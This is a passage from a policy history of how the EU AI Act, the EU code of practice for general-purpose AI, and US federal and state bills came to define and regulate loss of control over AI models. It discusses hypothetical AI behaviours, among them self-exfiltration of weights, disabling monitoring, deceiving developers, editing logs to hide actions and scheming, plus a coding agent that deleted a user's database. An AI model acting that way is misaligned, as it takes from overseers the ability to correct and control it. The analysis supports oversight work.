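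The critics had a better example in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Its third draft, in March 2025, required providers to assess the risk of loss of control but left risks to fundamental rights largely to their discretion. In 2019, by contrast, the EU expert group had put concerns about AGI in a footnote. Politicians who had negotiated the AI Act protested against the 2025 draft in a letter quoted by Eunews (2025). They insisted that "risks to fundamental rights and democracy are systemic risks" and that a code could not narrow a law after lawmakers had agreed on it.

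Others think the two sides mostly want the same laws. Charlotte Stix, who coordinated the EU expert group for a time, and Matthijs Maas argued in *Bridging the Gap* (2021) that people can agree on particular AI policies without agreeing on why they matter. ALLAI, founded by Dignum and two other members of the expert group, took this approach in *Trustworthiness of GPAI* (2024), its submission on general-purpose models. The submission lists "the risk of uncontrollable autonomy" alongside data protection, automation bias and job losses as problems that are already well known.

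The expert group's history also gives no sign that the warning about AGI took space from the protections against surveillance. Metzinger wanted firm limits on facial recognition and citizen scoring as well as a serious passage on AGI, and he lost most of both. The draft covered all of this in about two pages.

The same oversight duties can, up to a point, both protect fundamental rights and guard against loss of control. A hospital that uses AI to rank patients for treatment might have to keep logs, test the system before using it, train staff to overrule it and be able to turn it off. Those duties help a patient whom the system has ranked unfairly, and they also help if the system starts to behave in ways nobody intended. The AI Act requires some users of high-risk systems to assess the impact on fundamental rights, and it also has an article on human oversight.

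But the hospital's duties begin when it puts the system to use, and its staff can rely on the off switch. A developer training a very capable model needs to know whether it could copy itself elsewhere or might behave well only while people are watching. An appeals procedure and a bias audit would not reveal either risk. Likewise, a perfectly contained and obedient system can still discriminate against half the patients.

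Some campaigners have returned to red lines as a way to cover both. *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026), by The Future Society, describes a campaign that the organisation helped launch in September 2025, which asks governments to agree on enforceable limits on the behaviour and capabilities of AI systems. The campaign suggests banning mass surveillance and AI that impersonates people, both close to items on Metzinger's 2018 list. It also suggests banning the development of any system that people could not shut down immediately if they lost control of it.

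## How the EU AI Act came to name loss of control

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, mentions loss of control in one of its 180 recitals, though the EU has not banned the development of systems that nobody could shut down. Recital 110 refers to "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". That phrase was not in the Commission's proposal of April 2021, and the earliest draft known to contain it dates from 6 December 2023, two days before negotiators agreed on the law. For much of the time between the proposal and that draft, negotiators argued about whether the law should cover the models most likely to raise such issues.

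### A product-safety law with rights added

The EU can legislate only where its treaties give it the power, and no treaty article specifically concerns dangerous machines. For the AI Act, the Commission relied mainly on Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the EU, which allows common rules for the internal market, and on Article 16, which covers data protection. *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024) calls the Act a hybrid, mostly about product safety, standards and consumer protection, with some provisions on fundamental rights. As with other products, most duties start when somebody places a system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.

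How strict those duties are depends on the system's intended purpose, as its provider states it in the instructions and sales material. The Act bans a few uses, sets detailed requirements for "high-risk" ones such as ranking job applicants, and leaves most others alone. The Commission expected no more than 5 to 15 per cent of AI applications to be high-risk. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (Gasiola, Cen and Zufall, 2026) gives the example of emotion recognition at work. The law as adopted bans employers from using AI to read workers' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons, so the same software could be banned for one purpose and allowed for another.

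Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must assess its risks, document it, test it and show that it meets the requirements. For most systems in sensitive areas such as hiring and education, the provider does this check itself. Outside bodies check some biometric systems, as well as AI in products that already need outside inspection, such as medical devices.

Article 14, on human oversight, is the main provision on control. The provider must design a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, watch for automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and interrupt it with a "stop" button or something similar. This button would be compulsory, unlike the off switch in the European Parliament's 2017 licence for robot designers, which was optional in practice. In an accompanying recital, the Commission added that, where appropriate, systems should have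 built-in constraints that "cannot be overridden by the system itself". This was the closest the 2021 proposal came to describing a machine that works around its limits.

These are good rules for a system with a defined job. A hospital that buys software to rank emergency patients knows what the software is for, who should watch it and when to switch it off. But Article 14 covers risks that arise when people use a system for its intended purpose or misuse it in foreseeable ways. It barely addresses systems that pursue a purpose of their own, and it applies only to high-risk systems.

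### Models with no intended purpose

Suppose a small software firm buys access to a developer's large language model and uses it to build a tool that ranks job applicants. Under the 2021 proposal, the firm was the provider of a high-risk system and had to meet all the requirements, even those that depended on how the developer had trained the model. The developer only had to cooperate "as appropriate", according to *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, a history of the drafting.

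In November 2021, Slovenia held the presidency of the Council, which represents the member states' governments, and proposed a new Article 52a to clarify that general-purpose systems were outside the law unless somebody used them in a high-risk application. The accompanying recital, quoted in Open Future's *Slovenian presidency proposal to exclude GPAI from scope* (2021), stated that such systems "should not be considered as having an intended purpose", so selling one would trigger no duties.

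This followed from the Commission's design, which tied risk to purpose and so gave the law no way to measure the risk of a product without one. The result was also convenient for developers, who could sell the most capable systems with no obligations under the Act.

France took over the presidency in January 2022 and reversed the approach. Its text gave general-purpose systems a definition and a title of their own, and applied some of the high-risk requirements to those that customers might use in high-risk ways. According to Agence Europe, member states discussed a version on 17 May that included systems released as open-source software.

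The Council unanimously adopted its position under the Czech presidency on 6 December 2022 (Council of the European Union, 2023), six days after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The position kept the French idea but left the details to later Commission rules, postponing a dispute among governments. Providers could also avoid the requirements by stating in their terms that customers must not use the system for anything high-risk.

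The governments were mainly deciding how to divide the work of compliance between a developer and its customers, and none of these texts was about losing control of a model. Dividing that work is a reasonable task for product law, and the focus on it explains why general-purpose AI entered the Act as a supply-chain problem.

### Parliament's foundation-model rules

The European Parliament moved more slowly, so it had time to react to ChatGPT. A negotiating text of April 2023, apparently Parliament's, called *Compromise proposal on General purpose AI systems/value chain* (2023), sensibly warned that a provider's declared performance figures do not prove how a system will perform in future.

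In the position it adopted on 14 June 2023, Parliament proposed duties for developers of "foundation models", large models that others can adapt to many tasks. These duties would have applied regardless of how customers used the models. According to *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, developers would have had to identify foreseeable risks to people's health, safety and rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law. They would also have had to reduce those risks, with independent experts involved, and document any that remained.

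Article 28b of that text also required developers to achieve appropriate levels of performance, predictability, interpretability, "corrigibility", safety and cybersecurity throughout a model's life. "Corrigibility" comes from AI safety research, where a corrigible system is one that lets people correct it or switch it off. Parliament did not define the word, and some members may have taken it to mean only that developers should be able to fix bugs. Even so, the requirement was in an operative provision and applied to the model itself. Parliament also made it a general principle that AI should work in a way people could appropriately control and oversee.

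Parliament added a requirement to assess effects on fundamental rights, which became Article 27 of the Act. It applies to public bodies, private companies providing public services, and firms that assess credit or price life and health insurance. Before using certain high-risk systems, they must describe whom the system will affect, what could go wrong, how people will oversee it and how the organisation will respond if a risk materialises. Parliament had wanted the duty to cover nearly all organisations using high-risk systems, but negotiators narrowed it considerably.

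The assessment helps a little with control because it makes an organisation decide who will oversee a system before relying on it. But it does not apply to AI that manages critical infrastructure such as electricity and water. Although that exception makes some sense for a rights assessment, it makes very little for loss of control, since people would particularly want to be able to stop a system running part of a power grid.

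### Lobbying before the December deal

Companies had been lobbying over the Act since before ChatGPT was released. *Time* reported in June 2023 that OpenAI had told EU officials the previous year that its model GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system. Also in June 2023, more than 150 executives of European companies signed an open letter warning that Parliament's text would damage Europe's competitiveness.

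In November the French, German and Italian governments proposed that developers of foundation models follow codes of conduct, at first without sanctions, instead of statutory requirements. Two European developers, Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany, had argued against binding rules. Mistral's advisers included Cédric O, France's digital minister until 2022.

Others pressed just as hard for binding rules. Stanford CRFM (2023), a university research centre on foundation models, lists among them the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, the Ada Lovelace Institute, the AI Now Institute, the Future of Life Institute and organisations of European artists. Some cared most about extreme risks, some about discrimination and others about copyright. It also lists the philosopher Luciano Floridi, who had reportedly threatened to leave the EU's expert group if its guidelines discussed artificial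 general intelligence. This is not really inconsistent, because someone can think superintelligence implausible and still want a developer to test a model that millions of people use.

Creative Commons, which promotes open licensing, wanted documentation for all models and stricter duties only for those in wide commercial use. Its *On Openness Copyright EU AI Act Final Version Appears to Include Promising* (2023) called the eventual technical threshold "arbitrary".

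### How the text changed in eight days

The Commission tried to break the deadlock on 19 November with a compromise that imposed extra duties only on the most capable models and relied on codes of practice for the details. Spain, which then held the presidency, sent governments its own version on 28 November, in Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023). It assured them that the provisions contained "only very limited obligations". A further draft of 6 December, *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems*, was noticeably tougher. This is how the two compare with Parliament's position:

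| | Parliament, 14 June | Presidency, 28 November | Compromise draft, 6 December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models with the strictest duties | All foundation models | Thresholds of 10²⁶ training operations and 10,000 business users | Threshold of 10²⁵ training operations |
| What the risks endanger | Health, safety, rights, environment, democracy, rule of law | Products, capital, services and society, including national security and public health | Public health, safety, security, fundamental rights and society |
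| Adversarial testing | Extensive testing, with independent experts | Not among the listed duties | Required |
| Risks arising during development | Covered | Not mentioned in the duty to assess risks | Covered |
| Wording on control | Corrigibility, as a duty | None in the main duties | "Issues of control", in a recital |

The change to the threshold mattered most in practice. At 10²⁶ operations, the rule would probably have applied to no model then on sale, but outside estimates put OpenAI's GPT-4 slightly above 10²⁵. The word "development" also matters, because a developer can lose control of a model before selling it, although the Act's research exemption complicates this.

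Parliament got a lower threshold and stronger testing but lost the duty of corrigibility. Negotiators instead required developers to assess and reduce "systemic risks" and mentioned control in the recital explaining that term. This more general duty can cover dangers that nobody listed, but it is vaguer about whether a developer must be able to correct its own model.

Open Future's *Final compromise language on GPAI systems and open source emerges* (2023) noted on 7 December that negotiators had agreed on general-purpose models. They agreed on the whole law the next day. Parliament approved the Act in March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions, and it entered into force that August.

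### Where the wording on control came from

The phrase about control comes almost word for word from the UK Government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which 28 countries and the EU had agreed to at the start of November. There, too, governments referred to misuse and to "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent".

Most of what follows in the recital comes from another diplomatic text, the G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*. G7 leaders had agreed to it on 30 October, according to CAIDP's *Hiroshima AI Process*. The recital and the code both list weapons, cyberattacks, control of physical systems, models that copy themselves or train other models, bias, disinformation and chain reactions, in nearly the same order. They also share the odd phrase "an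 entire domain activity". The Hiroshima code has no item on alignment or control, so somebody evidently combined the two diplomatic texts.

The recital attributes the list to "international approaches". The draft of 6 December has the ungrammatical phrase "international approaches such have so far identified". The stray "such" suggests that an earlier version named the approaches and that somebody cut the names in a hurry. The adopted text, in Future of Life Institute's *Recital 110*, omits the word but makes almost the same point about control.

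It is less clear who proposed the phrase, because the Commission, Parliament and the Council negotiate in private and the draft does not attribute this recital to anyone. The Commission is the most likely source, because the draft marks changes against a "Commission compromise proposal v2" and labels another recital, on training data, as Parliament's proposal. The Commission had also taken part in both international processes. This evidence is only suggestive, and a member state or Parliament could still have asked for the wording.

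There is also no sign that anyone opposed this phrase in particular. The documented objections concerned binding rules for models, the threshold and open-source software. France, Germany, Italy and Spain had all been represented at Bletchley five weeks earlier, so rejecting the words would have been awkward for them. Borrowing the phrase from the Bletchley Declaration was a good way to avoid an argument, whether or not anyone intended that.

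In 2016 Mady Delvaux wrote a much more alarming recital on humanity's capacity to control its own creation, and the Legal Affairs Committee cut it. The 2023 recital does not mention a threat to the species or describe what losing control would involve. But it explains a term on which binding duties depend, while Delvaux's warning had no duties attached to it. A developer who ignores the 2023 recital may therefore find it harder to show compliance with the law.

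The recital's wording is also narrower than the idea of loss of control, because "relating to alignment with human intent" ties the problem to misalignment, which is only one of its possible sources. A court could still read the recital broadly, since its list only gives examples.

### When a model poses systemic risk

Article 51 puts a general-purpose model in the strict category if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes a model has them if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, or basic arithmetic steps.

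A common rule of thumb estimates training compute as 6 × *N* × *D*, where *N* is the number of parameters (the model's adjustable values) and *D* is the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. A model with 70 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens needs about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below the threshold. A model with 400 billion parameters trained on the same data needs about 3.6 × 10²⁵, which is well above it.

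A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will. The developer can argue that the model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk, and the Commission decides. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, for example because of its capabilities or number of users, and it can change the threshold.

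The history of the drafting traces the idea of a compute threshold to a group it calls the Center for AI Governance, apparently the research organisation GovAI, and to a July 2023 paper that suggested 10²⁶. Negotiators considered figures as low as 10²¹. A compute threshold is useful because developers can estimate a model's training compute before training starts, when nobody can yet test what the model will do. But developers keep finding ways to get more capability from less compute, so a fixed threshold will gradually miss dangerous models and catch ordinary ones. The power to designate models individually partly solves the problem of missed dangerous models, but only if officials know that those models exist.

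Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, object to the Act's definition of systemic risk as well as the number. The Act requires a systemic risk to be "specific to" the capabilities of the most advanced models. In finance, where the term comes from, systemic risk usually arises from how institutions depend on one another, so a failure at one small bank can spread. Hacker and colleagues argue that the Act's definition therefore leaves out small AI systems embedded in important institutions, and failures that arise when several models interact.

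Their criticism applies especially to gradual loss of control. A bank could let a cheap model, rather than a frontier one, set credit limits until none of its staff could do the work. Thousands of firms could lose the same skills without any single model posing a systemic risk in the Act's sense. A sudden loss, in which a model evades its developers, fits the Act's definition better because it probably requires advanced capabilities.

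Even then the fit is imperfect, because the risk must also be one that can spread "at scale across the value chain". That phrase suggests a flaw passing from a model into the products that customers build on it, whereas a model that copies itself to a stranger's server spreads in another way. Negotiators did remove one obstacle after the 6 December draft, which required a systemic risk to affect the market through the model's reach *and* have negative effects on people or society. The adopted definition replaces "and" with "or", so a model with few users can qualify.

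### Article 55 and the Code of Practice

Article 55 gives the provider of a model in the strict category four further duties. The provider must evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave. It must assess and reduce systemic risks that may come from developing, selling or using the model. It must keep track of serious incidents and report them without undue delay. It must also protect the model and the computers that hold it against theft and attack.

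The article does not mention control or specify how much testing is enough. Legislators wanted a code of practice to fill in such details. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, appointed independent experts to lead the drafting, and nearly 1,000 people and organisations took part.

Bengio chaired the working group on technical ways of reducing risk. Marietje Schaake, one of the three Liberals who in 2016 had wanted to delete Delvaux's recital about control, chaired the group on companies' internal risk management. She had been objecting to a prediction about the distant future, and by 2024 there were models to test.

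The first draft of the Code, in November 2024, listed both loss of control and large-scale discrimination as systemic risks. By the third draft, in March 2025, assessing discrimination had become largely optional, which contributed to the protest by politicians who had negotiated the Act. The final Code of 10 July 2025 is a compromise. Providers must consider risks to fundamental rights and to society as a whole when they identify possible risks, but they must always assess four specific risks: loss of control, harmful manipulation, cyberattacks, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

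Suppose a company that has signed the Code trains a model that can write software for hours without help. Its staff first have to describe how people might lose control of the model, for example if it disabled its monitoring or copied itself elsewhere. They then test whether it can do these things and whether it tends to, normally alongside independent evaluators. Next, they estimate the risk and compare it with limits the company set in advance. If the risk is too high, the company has to add safeguards or hold the model back. It must also send the AI Office a report explaining its decision before release.

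The company chooses its own limits, which is the weakest part of the process. A cautious company and a reckless one could run the same test, get the same result and reach opposite decisions while following their own frameworks. The AI Office can challenge a limit that looks too generous, but has no official figure to compare it with.

The Code is stronger on incident reporting. A signatory must send an initial report within five days of a serious cybersecurity breach involving its model, even if nobody has been hurt. The Code expressly includes cases in which a model copies its own weights, the numbers that make it work, out of the company's systems. Here the signatories have promised more than the Act clearly requires.

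The various texts differ in legal force:

| Text | What it contributes | Legal force | Who must act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 14 | People can override and stop a high-risk system | Law, but postponed | Providers, through design |
| Article 55 | Assessing and reducing systemic risks | Law, in application since August 2025 | Providers of the most capable models |
| Recital 110 | "Issues of control" as an example of such risks | Guides interpretation | Nobody |
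| Code of Practice | Loss of control as a risk to assess every time | Voluntary | Signatories |

Most leading Western developers signed the Code, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code went beyond the Act. A company that does not sign must still comply with Article 55 and show the Commission that it has done so by other adequate means. If it left loss of control out of its assessment, it would have to explain why this was not a systemic risk. That is harder to argue because recital 110 mentions the danger, although a recital cannot itself create a duty to assess it.

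### Enforcement, and the half of the Act that must wait

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission has been able to enforce them only since 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, evaluate models itself, order a provider to reduce a risk, and restrict or recall a model. It can also fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

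The European Commission's press release *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists loss of control among the risks that providers of the most advanced models must address, and mentions recent public concern about "AI acting outside human control". The press release has no legal force, but it shows that the enforcing authority reads Article 55 as covering loss of control, whether or not a company has signed the Code. The AI Office's new lead scientific adviser, Alessandro Abate, specialises in the verification and control of AI systems. People who work for providers can now report violations to the Office through a secure channel.

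The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply on the same day. In July 2025, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, had asked for a two-year pause on both those rules and the rules for models. On 19 November, the Commission proposed a delay for high-risk systems (European Commission, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2025). Negotiators reached an agreement on 6 May 2026 (Council of the European Union, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2026), and Parliament endorsed the amendments on 16 June (European Parliament, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). They took effect on 27 July, six days before the original deadline.

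The official text, in Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), moves the start of the rules for sensitive uses such as hiring, credit and policing to 2 December 2027, and for AI in regulated products such as medical devices to 2 August 2028. Legislators explained that the technical standards were late and that many countries had not set up the authorities to supervise companies.

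The postponed half includes Article 14, the duty of organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to competent people, and the rights impact assessment. The binding requirement that somebody can stop a system therefore does not yet apply. The rules for models already apply, but control appears in them only in a recital and a voluntary code.

The two halves also address different kinds of loss of control. Testing a frontier model may reveal whether it would resist its developers, which would be a sudden loss. Keeping trained people who can overrule a system in a hospital or a welfare office protects against gradual loss, and the delay affects this protection most.

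Some effects will outlast the new deadlines. Suppose a private hospital and a public hospital buy the same patient-ranking software in November 2027, before the rules apply. If the software does not change significantly afterwards, the private hospital may never have to follow the rules for it. The rules are stricter for systems meant for public authorities, so the public hospital would have until August 2030 to comply. This gives sellers some reason to put products on the market early and then leave the design alone, which is the wrong incentive for software that may need correcting.

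The amendments also weaken the general duty to train staff. Organisations previously had to ensure, as far as they could, that staff understood AI well enough. They now have to take measures to support that understanding, without guaranteeing any particular level. For machinery, the Commission will write the oversight requirements into the machinery rules by August 2028. This is less of a loss, because those rules already require learning machines to be correctable from January 2027.

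A fair argument for the delay is that, without standards, a company cannot easily tell how much training or testing the law expects. It might settle for a form and a nominal reviewer, as others have done under data protection law. This is a good argument for delaying the requirements on documentation and outside checks, but a weaker one for delaying the stop button, since an engineer can find out whether software stops without a standard.

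The amendments do strengthen enforcement where one company makes both the model and the system built on it, as with most well-known chatbots and agents. The AI Office can inspect such a company's premises in the EU, seal its records and impose daily penalties to make it comply with an order. Those powers will help the AI Office enforce Article 14 once it applies.

Even then, it will not apply to many AI agents. The coding agent that wiped its user's database was not being used for hiring, loan decisions or running a power station, so it would probably not have counted as high-risk. Its developer might have had to assess the underlying model under Article 55, but Article 14 would not have required a stop button for the agent.

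## American and other laws that define loss of control directly

In August 2024 California's legislature passed a bill that would have required developers of the largest AI models to be able to shut them down, whatever customers used them for. The governor vetoed it. Legislators in three American states and in Congress have since written rules about models that deceive their developers or escape their control. These texts address loss of control more directly than any rule about persons, jobs, data or products, because whether they apply depends at least partly on what the model itself does. How directly they address it depends mostly on whether they require someone to be hurt before they apply.

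### The 2023 executive order and SB 1047

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, the day G7 leaders agreed to the Hiroshima code. It created a category of "dual-use foundation models", meaning large general models that could seriously endanger security, the economy or public health. The order gave three examples: helping non-experts obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and permitting "the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation".

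Developers of such models had to tell the Commerce Department about their training plans, how they protected the model's weights, and the results of their safety tests, including any tests for self-replication. Until the department chose another threshold, the duty applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, even if nobody had been hurt and the model was not on sale. A company that found its model could evade oversight had to report this, but the order did not require the company to fix it.

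President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. In September 2024, the department had proposed a permanent rule requiring quarterly reports, but had not finished it.

California's SB 1047, which State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024, would have gone much further. It covered models that used more than 10²⁶ operations and cost over $100 million to train. *SB 53* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of a later bill for a hearing on 16 July 2025, summarises the main duties in SB 1047. Before training a model, a developer would have had to adopt a safety protocol and be able to shut the model down. Before release, it would have had to assess the risks and add reasonable safeguards, subject to outside audit. The bill would also have barred developers from releasing or using a model that posed an unreasonable risk of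 catastrophic harm.

A "full shutdown" meant stopping training and every copy of the model that the developer controlled. Developers also had to consider whether switching a model off might disrupt critical infrastructure. This was sensible, since a power company, for example, may depend on a model by the time somebody wants to stop it.

Developers would have had 72 hours to report a safety incident, even if it injured no one. Incidents included a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user" and the escape of a model's weights, if the event demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm.

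Open-source developers objected that they could not recall a model once they had published it, so Wiener limited the bill's shutdown duty to copies under the developer's control. As a result, the bill did not require anyone to be able to stop a copy that had escaped. In July 2024, Anthropic argued that the state should hold companies responsible for catastrophes instead of policing their precautions in advance. Legislators then removed the attorney general's power to seek penalties before any harm or imminent danger.

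Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He agreed that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe", but said that any solution should be based on an empirical analysis of where AI was heading. He also objected that the bill selected models by size, although smaller ones might be as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting.

The objection about settings makes more sense for hiring software than for loss of control. A model that can copy itself to another server is dangerous because of that ability, whatever its owner bought it to do. A law that regulated AI only by setting would have the same problem with general-purpose models as the EU's test of intended purpose.

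### SB 53 and the need for an injury

After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts, and Wiener based a new bill, SB 53, on their June 2025 report. The bill mostly requires developers to disclose their safety practices, without setting a standard they must meet.

A large developer, meaning one with a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and annual revenue above $500 million, must publish a "frontier AI framework" explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. These are risks of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The law lists three kinds of conduct by a model that could lead to such an incident, including "evading the control of its frontier developer or user".

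The framework must also cover risks from the company's internal use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. This improves on laws that apply only once a model is sold, because a company's most capable model may be one that only its own staff use. The company must follow its framework and not mislead the public about it, but, as under the European code, it decides how much risk is acceptable.

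The legislature also named loss of control in its findings, alongside AI-enabled hacking and biological attacks, according to the text in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53* (2025), but it never defined the term.

The rules on reporting incidents changed most during the summer. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), a second analysis for a hearing on 11 September, describes a narrower bill than the one the committee had considered in July:

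| | July 2025 | September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their removal | Reportable | Reportable only if it causes death or bodily injury |
| Loss of control of a model | Reportable if it causes death, injury or financial damage | Reportable only if it causes death or bodily injury |
| A model deceives its developer to subvert controls, outside a test designed to make it do so | Reportable | Reportable only if this shows a materially increased catastrophic risk |
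| Ability to shut a model down | Developer must disclose whether it has this (committee amendment) | No rule |
| Assessments of risk from internal use | Public | Confidential summaries for the state |
| Independent audits | From 2030 (committee amendment) | No rule |

California legislators first required developers to be able to shut down their models, then asked them only to say whether they could, and within about a year had dropped that request.

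Some changes strengthened the bill. In July a risk had to threaten more than 100 people to count as catastrophic, and by September that number had fallen to 50. Smaller companies that train models above the computing threshold also have to report incidents. But the maximum penalty fell from $10 million in an intermediate version to $1 million.

The September analysis says that legislators narrowed the bill to address its opponents' concerns, but does not specify which changes addressed which opponents. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed the bill outright, while the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations opposed it unless it was amended. Anthropic supported it. The main changes came in amendments of 5 September. According to the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), a floor analysis, these amendments also turned the bill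 into the Transparency in Frontier AI Act. The essay *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does* likewise identifies the condition of death or injury as a late addition. The Senate gave its final approval on 13 September, by 29 votes to 8.

There was a reasonable case for narrowing the July wording on weights, but the legislature could have done so and still required a report whenever a model's weights left the company. "Unauthorized access" could have included an engineer who opened the wrong folder, and a state office that receives hundreds of such reports may miss an important one.

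In the earlier example, a system copies itself to rented servers and takes engineers three days to shut down, but harms nobody. The July text would have required its developer to report the removal of the weights, but the law as passed probably does not. If the system had also edited a log to hide its actions, the developer might have to report the deception, provided it showed a materially increased risk of catastrophe. The law therefore treats an open escape more leniently than a hidden one, although the developer loses control of the system in both cases.

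The emergency rule has the same weakness. A developer must alert the authorities within 24 hours if a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But on a plain reading, a loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only once it has hurt someone. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63* argued for reporting because governments must be able to intervene in incidents "before they escalate into catastrophic outcomes". That is the right aim, but the injury requirement partly defeats it.

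The state has other ways to find out. Large developers normally send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of their internal risk assessments every three months. Employees who work on safety incidents can report a specific and substantial danger to the attorney general, and the law protects them from retaliation. Neither route requires an injury, but they depend on companies reporting honestly and employees being willing to come forward.

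Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047. He called the new law a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature had already passed the RAISE Act, sponsored in the Assembly by Alex Bores, in June 2025. Its publication duties were similar to those in the final SB 53, and MultiState (2025), a firm that tracks state legislation, called the two bills similar. But its rules on incidents were much closer to those in SB 1047. They covered the escape of a model's weights, and autonomous behaviour by a model that no user had requested, if the event gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. The bill also prohibited releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm.

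Governor Kathy Hochul of New York signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amend it. The amended law largely adopts California's definitions. The amendments kept New York's 72-hour deadline but removed the broader definition of an incident and the prohibition on release. They also cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

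Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) copies California's definitions almost word for word. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026 and complained that Congress and the president had been "unwilling" to pass similar legislation, the Daily Herald reported. As in California, developers must report a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury.

The Illinois law is still better in several respects. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The 72 hours start when the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, so the developer cannot easily delay the report by prolonging its investigation.

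From 2028, large developers in Illinois must also hire independent auditors every year, a requirement California had dropped. The auditors may see unredacted documents, and neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. Auditors check whether the company has complied with the law and its own framework, so they could approve a company that had carefully followed a bad framework. They do not have to test whether anyone can stop the model.

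Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the three states' laws a de facto national standard, since developers offer their models nationwide. If so, the national standard requires developers to plan for loss of control but, in most cases, does not require them to report a loss of control that injures nobody.

### The Hawley-Blumenthal bill

A bill before Congress, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), contains a much broader definition of loss of control. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced it on 29 September 2025, the day Newsom signed SB 53. Hawley also backed the AI LEAD Act on product liability, introduced the same week, and the job-reporting bill that followed in November. Within about five weeks, he had thus used three framings of AI, proposing to regulate it as a product,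 a substitute for workers and a possible threat to human control.

The bill defines a "loss-of-control scenario" as one in which an AI system does any of seven things:

1. It behaves contrary to its instructions or programming.
2. It deviates from rules that its designers or operators have set.
3. It alters operating rules or safety constraints without authorisation.
4. It operates beyond its intended scope.
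5. It pursues goals other than the intended ones.
6. It subverts oversight or shutdown mechanisms.
7. It otherwise behaves unpredictably in a way that is harmful to humanity.

Only the last requires harm. The fifth is misalignment, which the European code lists only as a possible source. A separate category, "scheming behavior", covers systems that hide, or try to hide, their abilities or objectives.

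Read literally, the definition covers a railway company's chatbot that recommends a restaurant when it is supposed to discuss only tickets. The chatbot has broken a rule and gone beyond its scope, although anyone could quickly correct it. Such breadth would be a serious flaw in a law that punished every loss of control, but it matters less here because the bill uses the definition to decide what the government should test for. Evaluators can record minor errors like this one and then concentrate on the shutdown mechanism.

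The Department of Energy would run the tests, some of them classified, on systems trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers would have to take part and hand over code, training data and weights on request. Anyone who refused, or released a system without taking part, would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. According to a memo quoted in Axios' *Hawley and Blumenthal unveil AI evaluation bill* (2025), the programme would aim to collect data on how likely such incidents are.

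Reason (2025) described the bill as requiring "testing and approval before deployment", but the bill contains no approval step. A developer that cooperated fully could still release a system after receiving an alarming report. The department would, however, have to recommend a permanent system of oversight within 360 days, and could propose licensing. It would also have to prepare options for preventing or managing superintelligence, potentially including nationalisation. A MIRI staff member found "a handful of small issues" in the bill and otherwise thought it looked great (*The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act*, 2025). Hawley called it "common-sense testing and oversight", according to FedScoop.

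Legisletter's tracking page *S. 2938* showed no action on the bill after the Senate referred it to the commerce committee the day it was introduced. The bill faces the same January 2027 deadline as Hawley's other bills.

The table below compares the American texts. The third column covers California's SB 53, the amended RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, whose definitions are nearly the same. The later penalties for Illinois come from a summary by Carahsoft, a government technology supplier.

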